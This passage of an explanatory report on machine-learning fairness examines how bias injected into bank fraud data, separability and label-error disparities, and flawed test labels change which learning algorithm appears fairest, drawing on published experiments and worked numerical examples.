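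The set-up suggests that a learner trained on data with the disparity will give group A higher scores, even in a test period when the groups are equally fraudulent. Group A's FPR should then be higher and its FNR lower, and hiding the group column should prevent both. If only the test data have the disparity, the group column doesn't help predict fraud during training, so the learner should score the groups similarly and their error rates should be about equal. Precision will still be lower in group B because it has less fraud. The experiment on wrong labels, described below, gives some support to the first prediction, since it also made group A look more fraudulent in the training data alone.

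### More informative features in one group

For the separability disparity, the groups were equal in size and fraud rate. The team added two numerical features, x1 and x2, and drew their values from four two-dimensional bell curves, one for each combination of group and label. The fraudulent and honest applications formed separate clusters in group B but overlapped in group A, so x1 and x2 provided almost no information about fraud in group A. The difference was visible only when the team plotted each group separately.

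Group A's honest members were now refused more often than group B's, and its fraudsters also escaped more often. Pombal and colleagues describe group A as having the more adept fraudsters, whose skill at looking honest harms the group's honest members. The cause was a difference in precision, not prevalence, which was equal in the two groups. In a plot of the LightGBM results, precision is clearly skewed in favour of group B, which was not the case when the groups differed only in their fraud rates.

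Neither of the earlier remedies worked. The fraud rates were already equal, so there was nothing to equalise, and hiding the group column made the FPR gap wider. The paper does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a learner with the column can use x1 and x2 for group B and ignore them for group A. Without it, the learner has to apply one rule to everybody, so it is more likely to flag honest people in group A whose values resemble those of fraud cases in group B.

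A bank that removes the protected attribute as a precaution could therefore reduce or increase the FPR gap, depending on a property of the data it may never have checked.

### Label flips that harm a group and label flips that help it

The last two experiments changed labels in the training data and left the test labels correct. They were meant to imitate selective labels, where a bank treats its own past refusals as proven fraud. With a true overall fraud rate of 1%, the numbers work out as follows:

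| | Group A, true fraud rate | Group A, recorded in training | Group B, true and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that add false fraud | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Flips that hide real fraud | 1.33% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

In the first experiment, the two groups started with equal fraud rates. Pombal and colleagues then relabelled random honest applications from group A as fraud until its recorded fraud rate was twice that of group B. Because fraud is rare, they had to relabel only about 1% of the group's honest applications, but half of its recorded frauds were now false. Group A ended up with a higher false positive rate than group B, and the gap was wider than when group A really did have twice as much fraud. The researchers attribute this to two effects that both worked against group A. The false labels made the group look more fraudulent than it was, and they also made the classifier less precise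 for that group.

In the second experiment, the real amount of fraud was twice as high in group A as in the other group. The team relabelled random frauds in group A as honest until the recorded rates matched. The classifiers then tended to have equal FPRs and equal FNRs across the groups, so the wrong labels made the predictions fairer. The team treats this as a crude form of label massaging, an older technique that changes training labels on purpose to reduce unfairness. However, the relabelling removes half of group A's fraud examples, a third of all the fraud the learner could have learned from.

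The written results omit the effect of hiding the group column in these two experiments. Hiding it should have helped in the first, because the flips were random and a learner that couldn't identify group A couldn't link the false labels to it. This fits Jones and Glocker's finding that wrong labels for one group's medical images did little damage if the model couldn't tell the groups apart. In the second experiment, the flips had already removed most of the gap.

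Random flips are a poor imitation of selective labels, however. A bank's wrongly refused applicants are a special set of people, namely those whose applications looked like fraud to the previous classifier. If the bank records them all as fraudsters, the errors pile up around the old decision boundary and teach the next learner to repeat it. The experiment shows what false labels do when they fall on a group at random, which is a simpler problem. (In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal and colleagues fed a classifier's actual refusals back into its training data, though only with LightGBM.)

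### Which learners changed places

Random forests showed the clearest rank reversal. They were the fairest learner when the group was tied directly to fraud, and Pombal and colleagues call them the most robust on fairness in every condition except the separability disparity, under which they were the least fair and their results varied most from draw to draw. A bank that picked random forests for their fairness on data with unequal fraud rates would have ended up with the least fair learner if its own data had the separability disparity instead.

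This reversal concerns fairness alone. The text does not rank the learners by TPR under each condition, so we can't tell from it whether another learner dominated random forests under the separability disparity or the forests still caught enough fraud to stay on the Pareto front.

"Contrary to its counterparts", logistic regression had more balanced FPRs under the prevalence disparity than under the separability disparity. This doesn't show that the fairness ranking changed, because two learners can respond in opposite ways without changing places. Suppose that logistic regression's FPR ratio rose from 1.3 under the prevalence disparity to 1.6 under the separability disparity, while LightGBM's fell from 2.2 to 1.9 (invented figures). Logistic regression would still be fairer under both biases.

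The statement about logistic regression is also hard to reconcile with the one about random forests. If random forests were the fairest learner under the prevalence disparity, their FPR ratio was at least as close to 1 as logistic regression's. If they were the least fair under the separability disparity, their ratio was at least as far from 1. Logistic regression's ratio moved away from 1 between the two conditions, so the forests' ratio must have too, and logistic regression wasn't the exception. Either "counterparts" refers only to boosted trees and neural networks, or the claim about random forests is based on something other than the typical FPR ratio, such as the FNRs or the spread across draws.

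The study in effect compares four learners, because its main figure leaves out the other two. The figure omits XGBoost because its results were identical to LightGBM's, which is mild evidence that the differences between learners come from the methods and not the particular programs. It omits the single decision tree because the tree caught too little fraud.

### How much weight the results can bear

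The experiment is better controlled than comparisons across unrelated public datasets. All the learners trained on the same ten datasets in each condition, with the same applicants and the same 50 settings, so a difference between conditions can't be due to a different bank or a better-tuned competing learner.

The separability condition changed the amount of information in the data as well as the bias, because it added two useful features, x1 and x2, that the other conditions lacked. Random forests may have done badly because these features were informative for only one group, or because random forests handle a pair of strong new features differently from the other learners. A condition in which x1 and x2 were equally informative for both groups would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't describe one. It also describes only one degree of separability disparity, compared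 with two degrees of prevalence disparity.

The ten draws provide less evidence than ten independent datasets would, because only the invented columns changed between them. The applicants, the bank and the split between training and test months stayed the same. The draws therefore show how much the results depend on how applicants were randomly assigned to groups, but not whether random forests would behave the same way at another bank.

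The figures show only the classifier with the highest TPR for each learner and draw, out of as many as 6,000 classifiers per condition (six learners with 50 settings each, trained on ten datasets with and without the group column). This is reasonable for a bank that ignores fairness, but it shows little of what a learner could offer a bank that cares about it, because a setting that catches slightly less fraud may be much fairer. Later work by the same team suggests that the gain in fairness can be large. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2023) used the same bank's data to test ways of selecting and weighting the training examples, and improved fairness by up to 40 percentage points while losing less than one point of performance. The paper on the six learners doesn't mention separate months for choosing the best setting. If the team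 chose it on the test months, the TPRs are slightly too high for every learner.

Most of the results are in figures, and the text gives almost no values. Random forests came last on fairness under the separability disparity, but the text doesn't say by how much. With ten draws, the minimum and maximum each depend on a single dataset, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences between learners. Since all the learners used the same draws, it would have helped to report how often one learner was less fair than another. If random forests were less fair than LightGBM in all ten draws, chance would be an implausible explanation, but six out of ten would mean very little.

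The directions of the error gaps are better supported than the rankings. They follow largely from arithmetic, as Chouldechova's identity shows, and they held across learners. Only the experiment supports the reversal for random forests.

### Evidence since 2022

The paper by Pombal and colleagues appeared at a workshop on machine learning in finance, and nobody seems to have published a longer version or a direct replication. In August 2026 its publication page still offered only the paper, a preprint and a video. Outsiders would find an exact replication difficult because the bank's privacy rules prevent the team from releasing the records or describing them in more detail. The nearest substitute is the set of public synthetic datasets that Jesus and colleagues generated from the bank's data, but they tested only LightGBM on them, so their results cannot be used to check the ranking of learners.

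Ceccon and colleagues ran the closest later test. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, all with real protected attributes, and added bias to the training and validation data only. In one experiment they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. In another they relabelled some or all of that group's positive cases as negative. A positive label was good for the person in these tasks, for example a high income or access to treatment, so they measured unfairness as the advantaged group's TPR minus the disadvantaged group's TPR. The table gives averages over ten training runs, using logistic regression for the tabular data and deep neural networks for the images. The second column gives the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features.

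| Dataset and attribute | Group predictable from features | No added bias | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
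| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole group from the training data made the gap significantly wider in only two of the eight rows. This agrees with the coin-flip experiment and is in one respect a harder test, because these groups really do differ. It also helps explain the instability that Pombal and colleagues saw. Their smaller group shrank in the test data as well as the training data, whereas Ceccon and colleagues kept the group at full size in the test data and found little change. Much of the problem with a very small group may therefore come from measuring its error rates rather than from learning from it.

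Wrong labels did far more harm, as in the fraud experiment, but mainly where the features predicted the group well. Flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group added 0.47 to the gap for the chest X-rays and made no significant difference for COMPAS or census employment. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best predicted the group, one at a time, the flips did progressively less damage. In the fraud experiment the learners were given the group as a feature, which is the most damaging case.

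The label flips in the table, like those that made the fraud classifiers fairer, changed positives to negatives for one group. In both experiments, the classifier then predicted fewer positives in that group. This hurts people who want a loan, but in the fraud experiment it offset the excessive flagging of that group. The effect of a labelling error on fairness therefore depends on what a positive prediction means for the person and on how the groups compared before the error.

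Ceccon and colleagues report that random forests and support vector classifiers showed broadly the same trends as logistic regression. But they did not set out to rank the learners and did not create a separability disparity, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reversal for random forests.

The 2023 study of training examples tested one of the proposed remedies on groups defined by applicants' real ages. As a baseline, it discarded random honest applications until the groups' fraud rates matched. Among the classifiers that passed the 80% rule, the study's own methods, which were designed to address other dependencies on age as well, caught more fraud than this baseline. Balancing fraud rates, which was enough for the invented groups, was therefore not the best option for real ones. That study also used only LightGBM.

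Sérgio Jesus, the lead author of the public datasets, has since written a PhD thesis on stress-testing fairness with bank fraud data. He found that a model can predict very well in ordinary circumstances and still become much less fair when those circumstances change, according to *How can we measure the fairness of an AI system?*, an article from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The article gives no figures and does not compare learning algorithms.

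## Why logistic regression, trees, boosting and neural networks respond differently to the same bias

In the fraud experiment, random forests were the fairest learner under one bias and the least fair under another. Such reversals are possible because learners turn training data into scores in different ways, so a pattern that one fits easily may be hard for another to fit. Some of the effects below follow mathematically from how the learners work, and experiments support a few more. But many of the links between these effects and particular bias conditions are inferences that nobody seems to have tested directly.

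### Where a gap between groups comes from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in error rates between two groups into three parts, the same three that Petersen and colleagues later used for medical classifiers:

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

N is noise, the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. B is systematic error, which Chen and colleagues call bias, but this report uses that word for bias in the data. V is the variance in predictions between training samples.

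A separability disparity is mainly a difference in noise between groups. A rigid learner that can't fit both groups at once adds a difference in systematic error, and a flexible learner trained on few rows from one group adds a difference in variance. Modelling choices can reduce systematic error and variance but not the noise, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out is a property of the data.

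Noise drops out of a comparison between two learners on the same data when the measure is squared error, but it can affect comparisons of FPRs and FNRs. Chen and colleagues say that it drops out of any such comparison, but their formula for FPRs and FNRs multiplies the noise by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the learner agrees with the best possible prediction. The factor is 0.8 for a learner that agrees 90% of the time and 0.5 for one that agrees 75% of the time, because a prediction that differs from the best one sometimes matches an unusual outcome. A separability disparity can therefore affect the ranking of learners even though it is a property of the data.

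Chen and colleagues used census records to study the effect of variance, training models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they increased a random forest's training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference in false negative rate between men and women fell by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 in the false positive rate. Logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results, so the choice of learner sometimes matters little.

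### Logistic regression and effects that don't add up

Logistic regression adds up separate effects, so a column for the group gives each group its own constant, but every other feature keeps the same weight in both groups. This suits a pure prevalence disparity, in which group A has more fraud but fraudulent and honest applications otherwise look the same in both groups. Being in A then multiplies an applicant's odds of fraud by the same number whatever their other features, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the log-odds, z.

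Under a separability disparity, a feature may need a large weight in one group and a small one in the other, but logistic regression gives it a single compromise weight. Its additive form should therefore cope better with a prevalence disparity than with a separability disparity. In the fraud experiment, logistic regression's FPRs were more balanced under the prevalence disparity. But balanced FPRs are only loosely related to good fit, because a learner that fits a prevalence disparity perfectly still has unequal FPRs.

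A small invented example shows what the compromise does. A bank has 1,000 applicants in each of four cells, defined by group and by one yes-or-no feature x. Fraud is 40% in group A when x = 1 and 10% everywhere else:

| Cell | True fraud rate | Logistic regression | Two-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, x = 1 | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| A, x = 0 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| B, x = 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| B, x = 0 | 10% | 5% | 10% |

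The regression has to match the total fraud in group A and the total fraud among applicants with x = 1. Because it has no interaction term between group and x, it can match both totals only by making its estimate too low for the first cell and too high for the next two. The tree splits on group and then on x, so it estimates each cell separately.

Suppose the bank refuses everybody whose score is above 12%:

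| | Logistic regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, group A | 100% | 40% |
| FPR, group B | 50% | 0% |
| Difference in FPR | 50 points | 40 points |
| FPR ratio | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overall FPR | 73% | 18% |
| Overall TPR | 86% | 57% |

The tree is fairer by the difference and the regression is fairer by the ratio, but they aren't directly comparable because they refuse very different numbers of people. To match the regression's overall FPR, the tree would also have to refuse two-thirds of the applicants in the other three cells, chosen at random because their scores are tied. It would then catch the same 86% of fraud, with FPRs of 80% in group A and 67% in group B, a ratio of 0.83. The tree would therefore dominate the regression.

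At an overall FPR of 18% or less, both learners refuse only people from the first cell, and their decisions are equivalent. The regression's probabilities are wrong, but it still ranks the right people highest. In this example, its rigidity affects a bank that uses a fixed probability as its threshold, but not one that caps the FPR at 5%.

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) proves, in a formal model, that for every simple prediction function there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable. The proof does not guarantee that a learner will find this function from limited data.

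Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found a similar problem in data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea. They trained one logistic regression with columns for sex and age group and one without. Adding the columns reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. The model adjusted for sex and age separately, so it could not make a specific adjustment for young men. The increases amount to one or two more errors among the men and about three more among the women, so these figures alone are weak evidence, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data.

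### The same comparison when data are scarce

The simpler model has the advantage when the feature has the same relationship to fraud in both groups and there are few training rows. Suppose the fraud rate is 30% when x = 1 and 10% when x = 0 in both groups, and the bank has only 20 training rows for each combination of group and x. The tree scores each combination by the share of fraud among its 20 rows. When the true rate is 10%, there is a 32% chance that three or more of the 20 rows are fraud, which puts the score above the 12% threshold.

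There is a 44% chance that it happens in exactly one of the two groups. The tree would then usually refuse every honest applicant in that group and fewer than half of those in the other, although the groups don't differ.

Logistic regression estimates one group difference from all 80 rows, while the tree estimates a separate difference for each value of x, using 40 rows for each. On the log-odds scale, the regression's estimate has a little over half the standard error of the tree's estimate for applicants with x = 0. The regression's advantage grows with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features and a group column define 2,048 cells, but the regression describes them with only 12 numbers. In practice, a tree would stop splitting long before it had 2,048 leaves, which would make it somewhat less flexible.

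Chen and colleagues tried fitting a separate classifier to each group, which lets every feature have a different effect in each group. In their preliminary tests on real data, this increased the error in both groups, which they attributed to the smaller samples.

### Single trees and forests

A tree can represent the four-cell pattern easily, but the pattern that suits logistic regression is harder for it to represent because it can't add a constant for a whole group. To represent a prevalence disparity that affects everyone, it has to split on the group again in each branch, using only that branch's data. A tree may therefore capture the disparity in some branches and miss it in others, though this is an inference from how trees work.

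Group size matters more for a tree than for a regression. If the tree requires at least 50 rows per leaf and the smaller group has 100 rows, at most two leaves can consist of that group alone. Most of its members share leaves with the larger group and get scores based mainly on fraud in the larger group. This does no harm when the same rule suits both groups. If the developer allows tiny leaves, the tree can fit the smaller group's pattern, but it can also copy a single wrong label to every future applicant who lands in the same leaf.

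Isolated wrong labels should do less damage to a forest than to a single tree, because the forest averages many trees, and many of them train on resamples that leave out any given mislabelled row. Averaging can't help when the wrong labels are common enough to change a group's recorded fraud rate, since almost every tree then learns the same false pattern.

The random choice of features at each split may explain why forests changed rank in the fraud experiment. If a forest considers 5 of 30 features at each split, the group column is available at only about one split in six, and many branches never use it. Under a prevalence disparity, using the group column less makes the error rates more equal, because the gap comes from learning that one group has more fraud.

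Under the separability disparity, it could do the opposite. A tree that splits on the two added features but not on the group treats everybody alike, much as if the group column were hidden, and hiding that column widened the FPR gap. This explanation is conjecture, but making all the features available at every split would test it directly. If it is right, forests should then become less fair under the prevalence disparity and fairer under the separability disparity.

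### Boosting and the number of rounds

The first trees in a boosted model tend to pick up patterns that affect many people, because those patterns reduce the total error most. The model tends to pick up a pattern confined to a small group later, if the developer allows enough rounds.

*Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) demonstrates this with census data in which 11% of women earned more than $50,000. It compares two boosted models, one with 5 trees and one with 50. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 85% and 86%, but the 5-tree model predicted a high income for only 6% of women. The 50-tree model also predicted too few, though the shortfall was smaller.

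Stopping early should therefore hurt a small group whose pattern differs from the majority's, and the experiment supports this. Label bias should also do more damage as the number of rounds grows, although this is an inference. Once the model has learned the true pattern, a mislabelled row has a large remaining error, and later trees are fitted to that error.

Tree depth also matters. In the four-cell example, boosting with one split per tree would predict the same 35%, 15%, 15% and 5% as logistic regression, because a sum of one-feature trees is also additive. With two splits per tree, it could recover the true rates. So two banks that both use gradient boosting may have models that respond differently to a separability disparity.

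### Neural networks, size and label noise

A neural network's hidden units can represent combinations such as "group A and x = 1", but the network has to learn them in training. A heavy penalty on the weights keeps its predictions close to constant, while a large network with a light penalty can fit quirks of the training sample. Like boosting, a neural network should therefore be able to handle a separability disparity if there are enough rows, but its predictions for a small group may have high variance.

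In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyzed a much simplified network with one hidden layer, random first-layer weights and no nonlinear function. They divided the gap in error between groups under one shared model by the gap when a separate model is trained for each group. A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model amplifies the gap.

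With three features for every four training rows, networks with more parameters than rows mostly amplified the gap, and smaller ones mostly reduced it. With a heavy penalty or a short training time, the ratio was close to 1. Networks could amplify the gap even when the groups were the same size. Under the theory, a network's size and training time can therefore change its fairness even when the data stay the same.

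The team also trained an ordinary image network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each digit was coloured red or green at random, and the training labels were wrong for 5% of red digits and 25% of green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a single network trained on both had similar rates for the two colours, because the rule it learned from the cleaner red examples also worked for green digits.

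These flips went in both directions, so they left the correct rule unchanged. In Jones and Glocker's experiment, where all the flips turned one group's positives into negatives, the network's ability to recognise the group made the damage worse. Predicting how a network will respond to unequal label noise therefore also requires knowing whether the errors go in one direction.

The theory covers only squared error and normally distributed features, and its simplified network is a linear model that can't represent the four-cell pattern. Subramonian and colleagues warn that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks.

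### Underestimation and regularisation

The most direct experiments on how a learner's settings affect bias concern underestimation. Blanzeisky and Cunningham measured it with a score for the disadvantaged group:

underestimation score = share predicted positive / share actually positive

If 20% of the group deserve admission to a university and the classifier admits 10%, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the classifier admits as many people from the group as deserve admission, but not necessarily the ones who deserve it.

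The data described 5,000 invented university applicants, half in a favoured group and half in a disadvantaged one. IQ scores were random, test scores depended on IQ and group, and admission depended on the test score. The researchers trained seven learners on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest. The learners were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The researchers repeated each experiment twenty times and took the median.

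First they added random noise to the IQ and test scores, and underestimation got worse as the noise increased. Next they varied the strength of regularisation in the four learners where it can be set explicitly (the tree, boosting, the network and logistic regression), and stronger regularisation led to more underestimation. Finally they varied the overall share of positives from 10% to 30% and the representation of the disadvantaged group from 10% to 50%. Underestimation was worst when both were low. They plot the results but don't rank the learners in the text.

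The decision threshold probably explains much of this. The software normally predicts whichever class is more likely, a threshold of 50%. Suppose half of a group have a 60% chance of admission and the other half a 20% chance. The true admission rate is 40%, but the classifier admits the whole first half, so the underestimation score is 50% / 40% = 1.25. If noise or a heavy penalty makes everybody look average, all the predicted probabilities become 40%, the classifier admits nobody, and the underestimation score drops to 0. Anything that pulls the predicted probabilities towards an average below the threshold will have this effect. A bank that sets its threshold to reach a given FPR avoids this particular problem, because then only the order of the probabilities matters.

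Cunningham and Delany's earlier experiments suggest that the effect of bias also depends on the learner, at least with default settings. They added an invented minority group to two small datasets so that it made up 15% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. Logistic regression, the neural network, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes predicted too few positives in the group, but the decision tree, random forest and boosting didn't.

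The difference may come more from the learners' settings than from the learners themselves. A tree with no size limit can grow until each leaf contains only one class. It then predicts roughly as many positives as there are in the training data, even if it picks the wrong people. When Cunningham and Delany used recidivism data to train a tree limited to 30 leaves instead of one with 1,349, accuracy on new cases improved, but the smaller tree underestimated reoffending among white defendants by a larger margin.

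Regularisation can also reduce unfairness, as Perrone, Donini and colleagues at Amazon found in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020). They trained 1,000 models for each combination of learner and dataset, using forests, XGBoost, neural networks and linear models. The settings that control regularisation tended to have the largest effect on the demographic parity gap, and more regularisation tended to make the gap smaller. For forests the most influential setting was the maximum depth, and for linear models it was the weight penalty. Changing the settings of one forest that predicted reoffending reduced its gap from 0.13 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

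Perrone and colleagues suggest that a penalty shrinks the weight on the protected attribute and on features correlated with it. Two people who differ only in their group then get more similar scores.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they use different measures. In the census data, 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. A model so heavily regularised that it predicts a low income for everybody has a demographic parity gap of 0, the best possible value, but an underestimation score of 0, the worst. Changing the regularisation penalty alone could reverse the order of two learners on either measure, so anyone who compares learners should report how strongly each one was regularised.

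### Several learners trained on the same biased data

A more direct comparison comes from a study of synthetic training data. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave a language model 80 example records from the COMPAS reoffending data and used it to generate 5,000 new ones. In the biased version, 60% of the examples were invented records of African-American people who had reoffended. They trained four learners on the generated records and tested them on real ones. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, and macro F1 is a measure of performance that combines precision and TPR and gives both classes equal weight:

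| Learner | Macro F1, no added bias | Macro F1, added bias | Demographic parity gap, no added bias | Demographic parity gap, added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| TabPFN | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The same injected bias widened the gap for three learners but narrowed it for the random forest, so the random forest and logistic regression swapped places in the ranking. TabPFN dominated the other three learners in both conditions.

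The forest result is doubtful, however. Elsewhere in the paper, Recasens and colleagues report another result for a forest, with what appear to be the same language model, dataset, number of examples and levels of bias. There the gap rose from 0.12 to 0.29, with standard deviations of only 0.02 and 0.01. Random variation in training can't plausibly explain the difference between gaps of 0.12 and 0.52. The two results may come from different sets of generated records, or one may be an error. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the table is poor evidence that forests resist this bias. It also covers only one language model and one dataset.

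Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, trained three learners on five real datasets about credit and income. They divided the share of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group by the share in the advantaged group, so 1 means demographic parity:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.857 |
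| Taiwan credit | 0.570 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 1.777 | 1.672 | 1.654 |
| Give Me Credit | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| Census income | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.326 |

Boosting was the closest to parity on the Taiwan and home-equity data and the furthest from it on the German data. Logistic regression was the closest on Give Me Credit and the furthest on three of the others. Some of these differences are tiny, and the German test set had only 200 people. The datasets also differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the table which mechanism produced these rankings. All three learners passed the 80% rule on the same two datasets and failed it on the other three, so the dataset mattered more than the learner in this comparison.

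### What access to the protected attribute changes

Removing the group column from the four-cell example makes the two learners identical. With only x to use, both estimate a fraud rate of 25% when x = 1 and 10% when x = 0. At the 12% threshold they refuse everybody with x = 1, which gives an FPR of 40% in group A and 50% in group B. The ratio is exactly 0.8, better than either learner's ratio with the column at that threshold. But the wrongful refusals have shifted towards honest people in group B with x = 1, a cell where the fraud rate is only 10%. The overall TPR is 71%, between the regression's 86% and the tree's 57% with the column.

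When the group column is available, logistic regression can only use it to shift a whole group's scores up or down, while trees and forests can use it in only some branches. Neural networks, and boosting with deep enough trees, can learn both a general shift and differences between groups in how the features predict the outcome.

Deleting the group column should affect boosting and neural networks least when other features predict the group, because these learners can reconstruct it from combinations of features. Logistic regression can also use proxies, but only by adding their separate contributions. These are inferences, and testing them would require removing the column for every learner while varying how well the other features predict the group.

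Recasens and colleagues tested random forests with and without race as a feature. When race was included, the gap between groups grew markedly as they injected more bias, and the forest relied more heavily on race. Without race, the gap still grew slightly, which they attribute to other features that the injected records had linked to reoffending.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, trained four learners on American mortgage data without the protected attribute and tested whether prediction errors were distributed differently across groups. They found a significant difference for logistic regression, the random forest, gradient boosting and the neural network. They conclude that the unfairness comes from group differences in the lending data and isn't specific to one learner. That is the most likely explanation, though the gaps may still have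 differed in size between learners. The tree-based learners had the best combination of accuracy and fairness by the study's own measure, but the learners ranked differently under standard fairness criteria.

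## Rankings when training data and deployment data carry different biases

A bank compares learners on its own past records but uses the top-ranked one on future applicants. The comparison can mislead if the labels in the test records are wrong, or if the bias in the records differs from the bias in the future applicants' data. In the fraud experiment, the researchers flipped labels only in the training data, so they could still rank the learners on correct labels. A bank usually can't do this, because the same process produced both its training and test labels.

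### Test labels with the same errors as the training labels

Take 100 applicants, of whom 20 are fraudsters. The bank's records also list ten honest applicants as fraudsters. Model 1 flags the 20 real fraudsters, and model 2 flags all 30 people whom the records call fraudsters:

| | Model 1, by the records | Model 2, by the records | Model 1, in truth | Model 2, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
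| TPR | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Model 2 scores ten points higher than the other model when judged against the records, but ten points lower when judged against the applicants' true status. It refuses 10 of the 80 honest applicants, and the records wrongly list those ten as fraudsters, so the refusals count as correct.

The fairness ranking can also reverse, as in the earlier example of honest older applicants recorded as fraudsters. If all ten wrong labels here belong to older people, model 2 appears fairer and more accurate when judged against the recorded labels, although model 1 is better on both measures when judged against the true ones.

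Only the labels of the ten applicants on whom the models disagree affect the accuracy ranking, because the models are both right or both wrong about each of the other 90. Two models can therefore be ranked wrongly even on a test set with 97% correct labels, if the errors fall where the models disagree. Errors spread randomly across all cases do less harm. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4 on average, which leaves the better model ahead.

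Systematic errors are more likely to fall where models disagree, because a flexible model can learn them and a rigid one may not. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found evidence of this in image recognition. On mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and about 6% in the image benchmark ImageNet.

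Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the order of the models on the existing benchmarks. But when they gradually raised the share of mislabelled images, an 18-layer network overtook a 50-layer one on the corrected labels after an increase of only 6%. By the same logic, a bank's flawed records should make boosted trees with many rounds look better relative to logistic regression than they are, but the study didn't test tabular data or measure fairness.

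*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reports an experiment on offensive tweets in which wrong labels distorted fairness. Each of 1,471 tweets had about ten labels from crowd workers and a reference label from people told to consider the context. To simulate a bad case, the researchers kept only one crowd label per tweet, from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. They trained classifiers on these labels, adding ten tweets at a time, and tested them on both sets of labels.

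The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English than on other tweets when scored against the biased labels, but less accurate on them when scored against the reference labels. As the training set grew, the first gap shrank towards zero and the second widened. A developer with only the biased labels would have misidentified the disadvantaged group and concluded that more data was solving the problem.

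Li and colleagues compared five strategies for choosing which cases to label next, so their experiment doesn't rank learning algorithms. But they warn that comparing models by their measured bias can lead a developer to select the wrong one. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) report a similar problem in *ABCFair* for methods that correct unfairness. Some of these methods looked better on biased school data but did worse on less biased labels.

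### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Even with correct labels, a ranking can fail because the bias changes after training. Jesus and colleagues designed their public datasets, the Bank Account Fraud suite, partly to study this. The suite has a base dataset and five variants, each with a million synthetic applications over eight months. All come from one neural network that the team trained to imitate the bank's records, after adding noise to those records to protect privacy. The groups are applicants aged 50 or under and applicants over 50. The team trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two:

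| Dataset | Share of applicants, younger / older | Fraud rate in training, younger / older | Fraud rate in test, younger / older | Two added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | As in training | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | As in training | None |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | As in training | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | As in training | Help to detect fraud in the younger group |
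| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% | 1.5% / 1.5% | None |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | As in training | Help in the younger group in training, but not in the test months |

Variants II and IV both have a large prevalence disparity in the training data, but in variant IV it disappears in the test months. Variants III and V differ in the same way for separability disparity. Comparing the variants in each pair shows the effect of a change in bias between training and testing.

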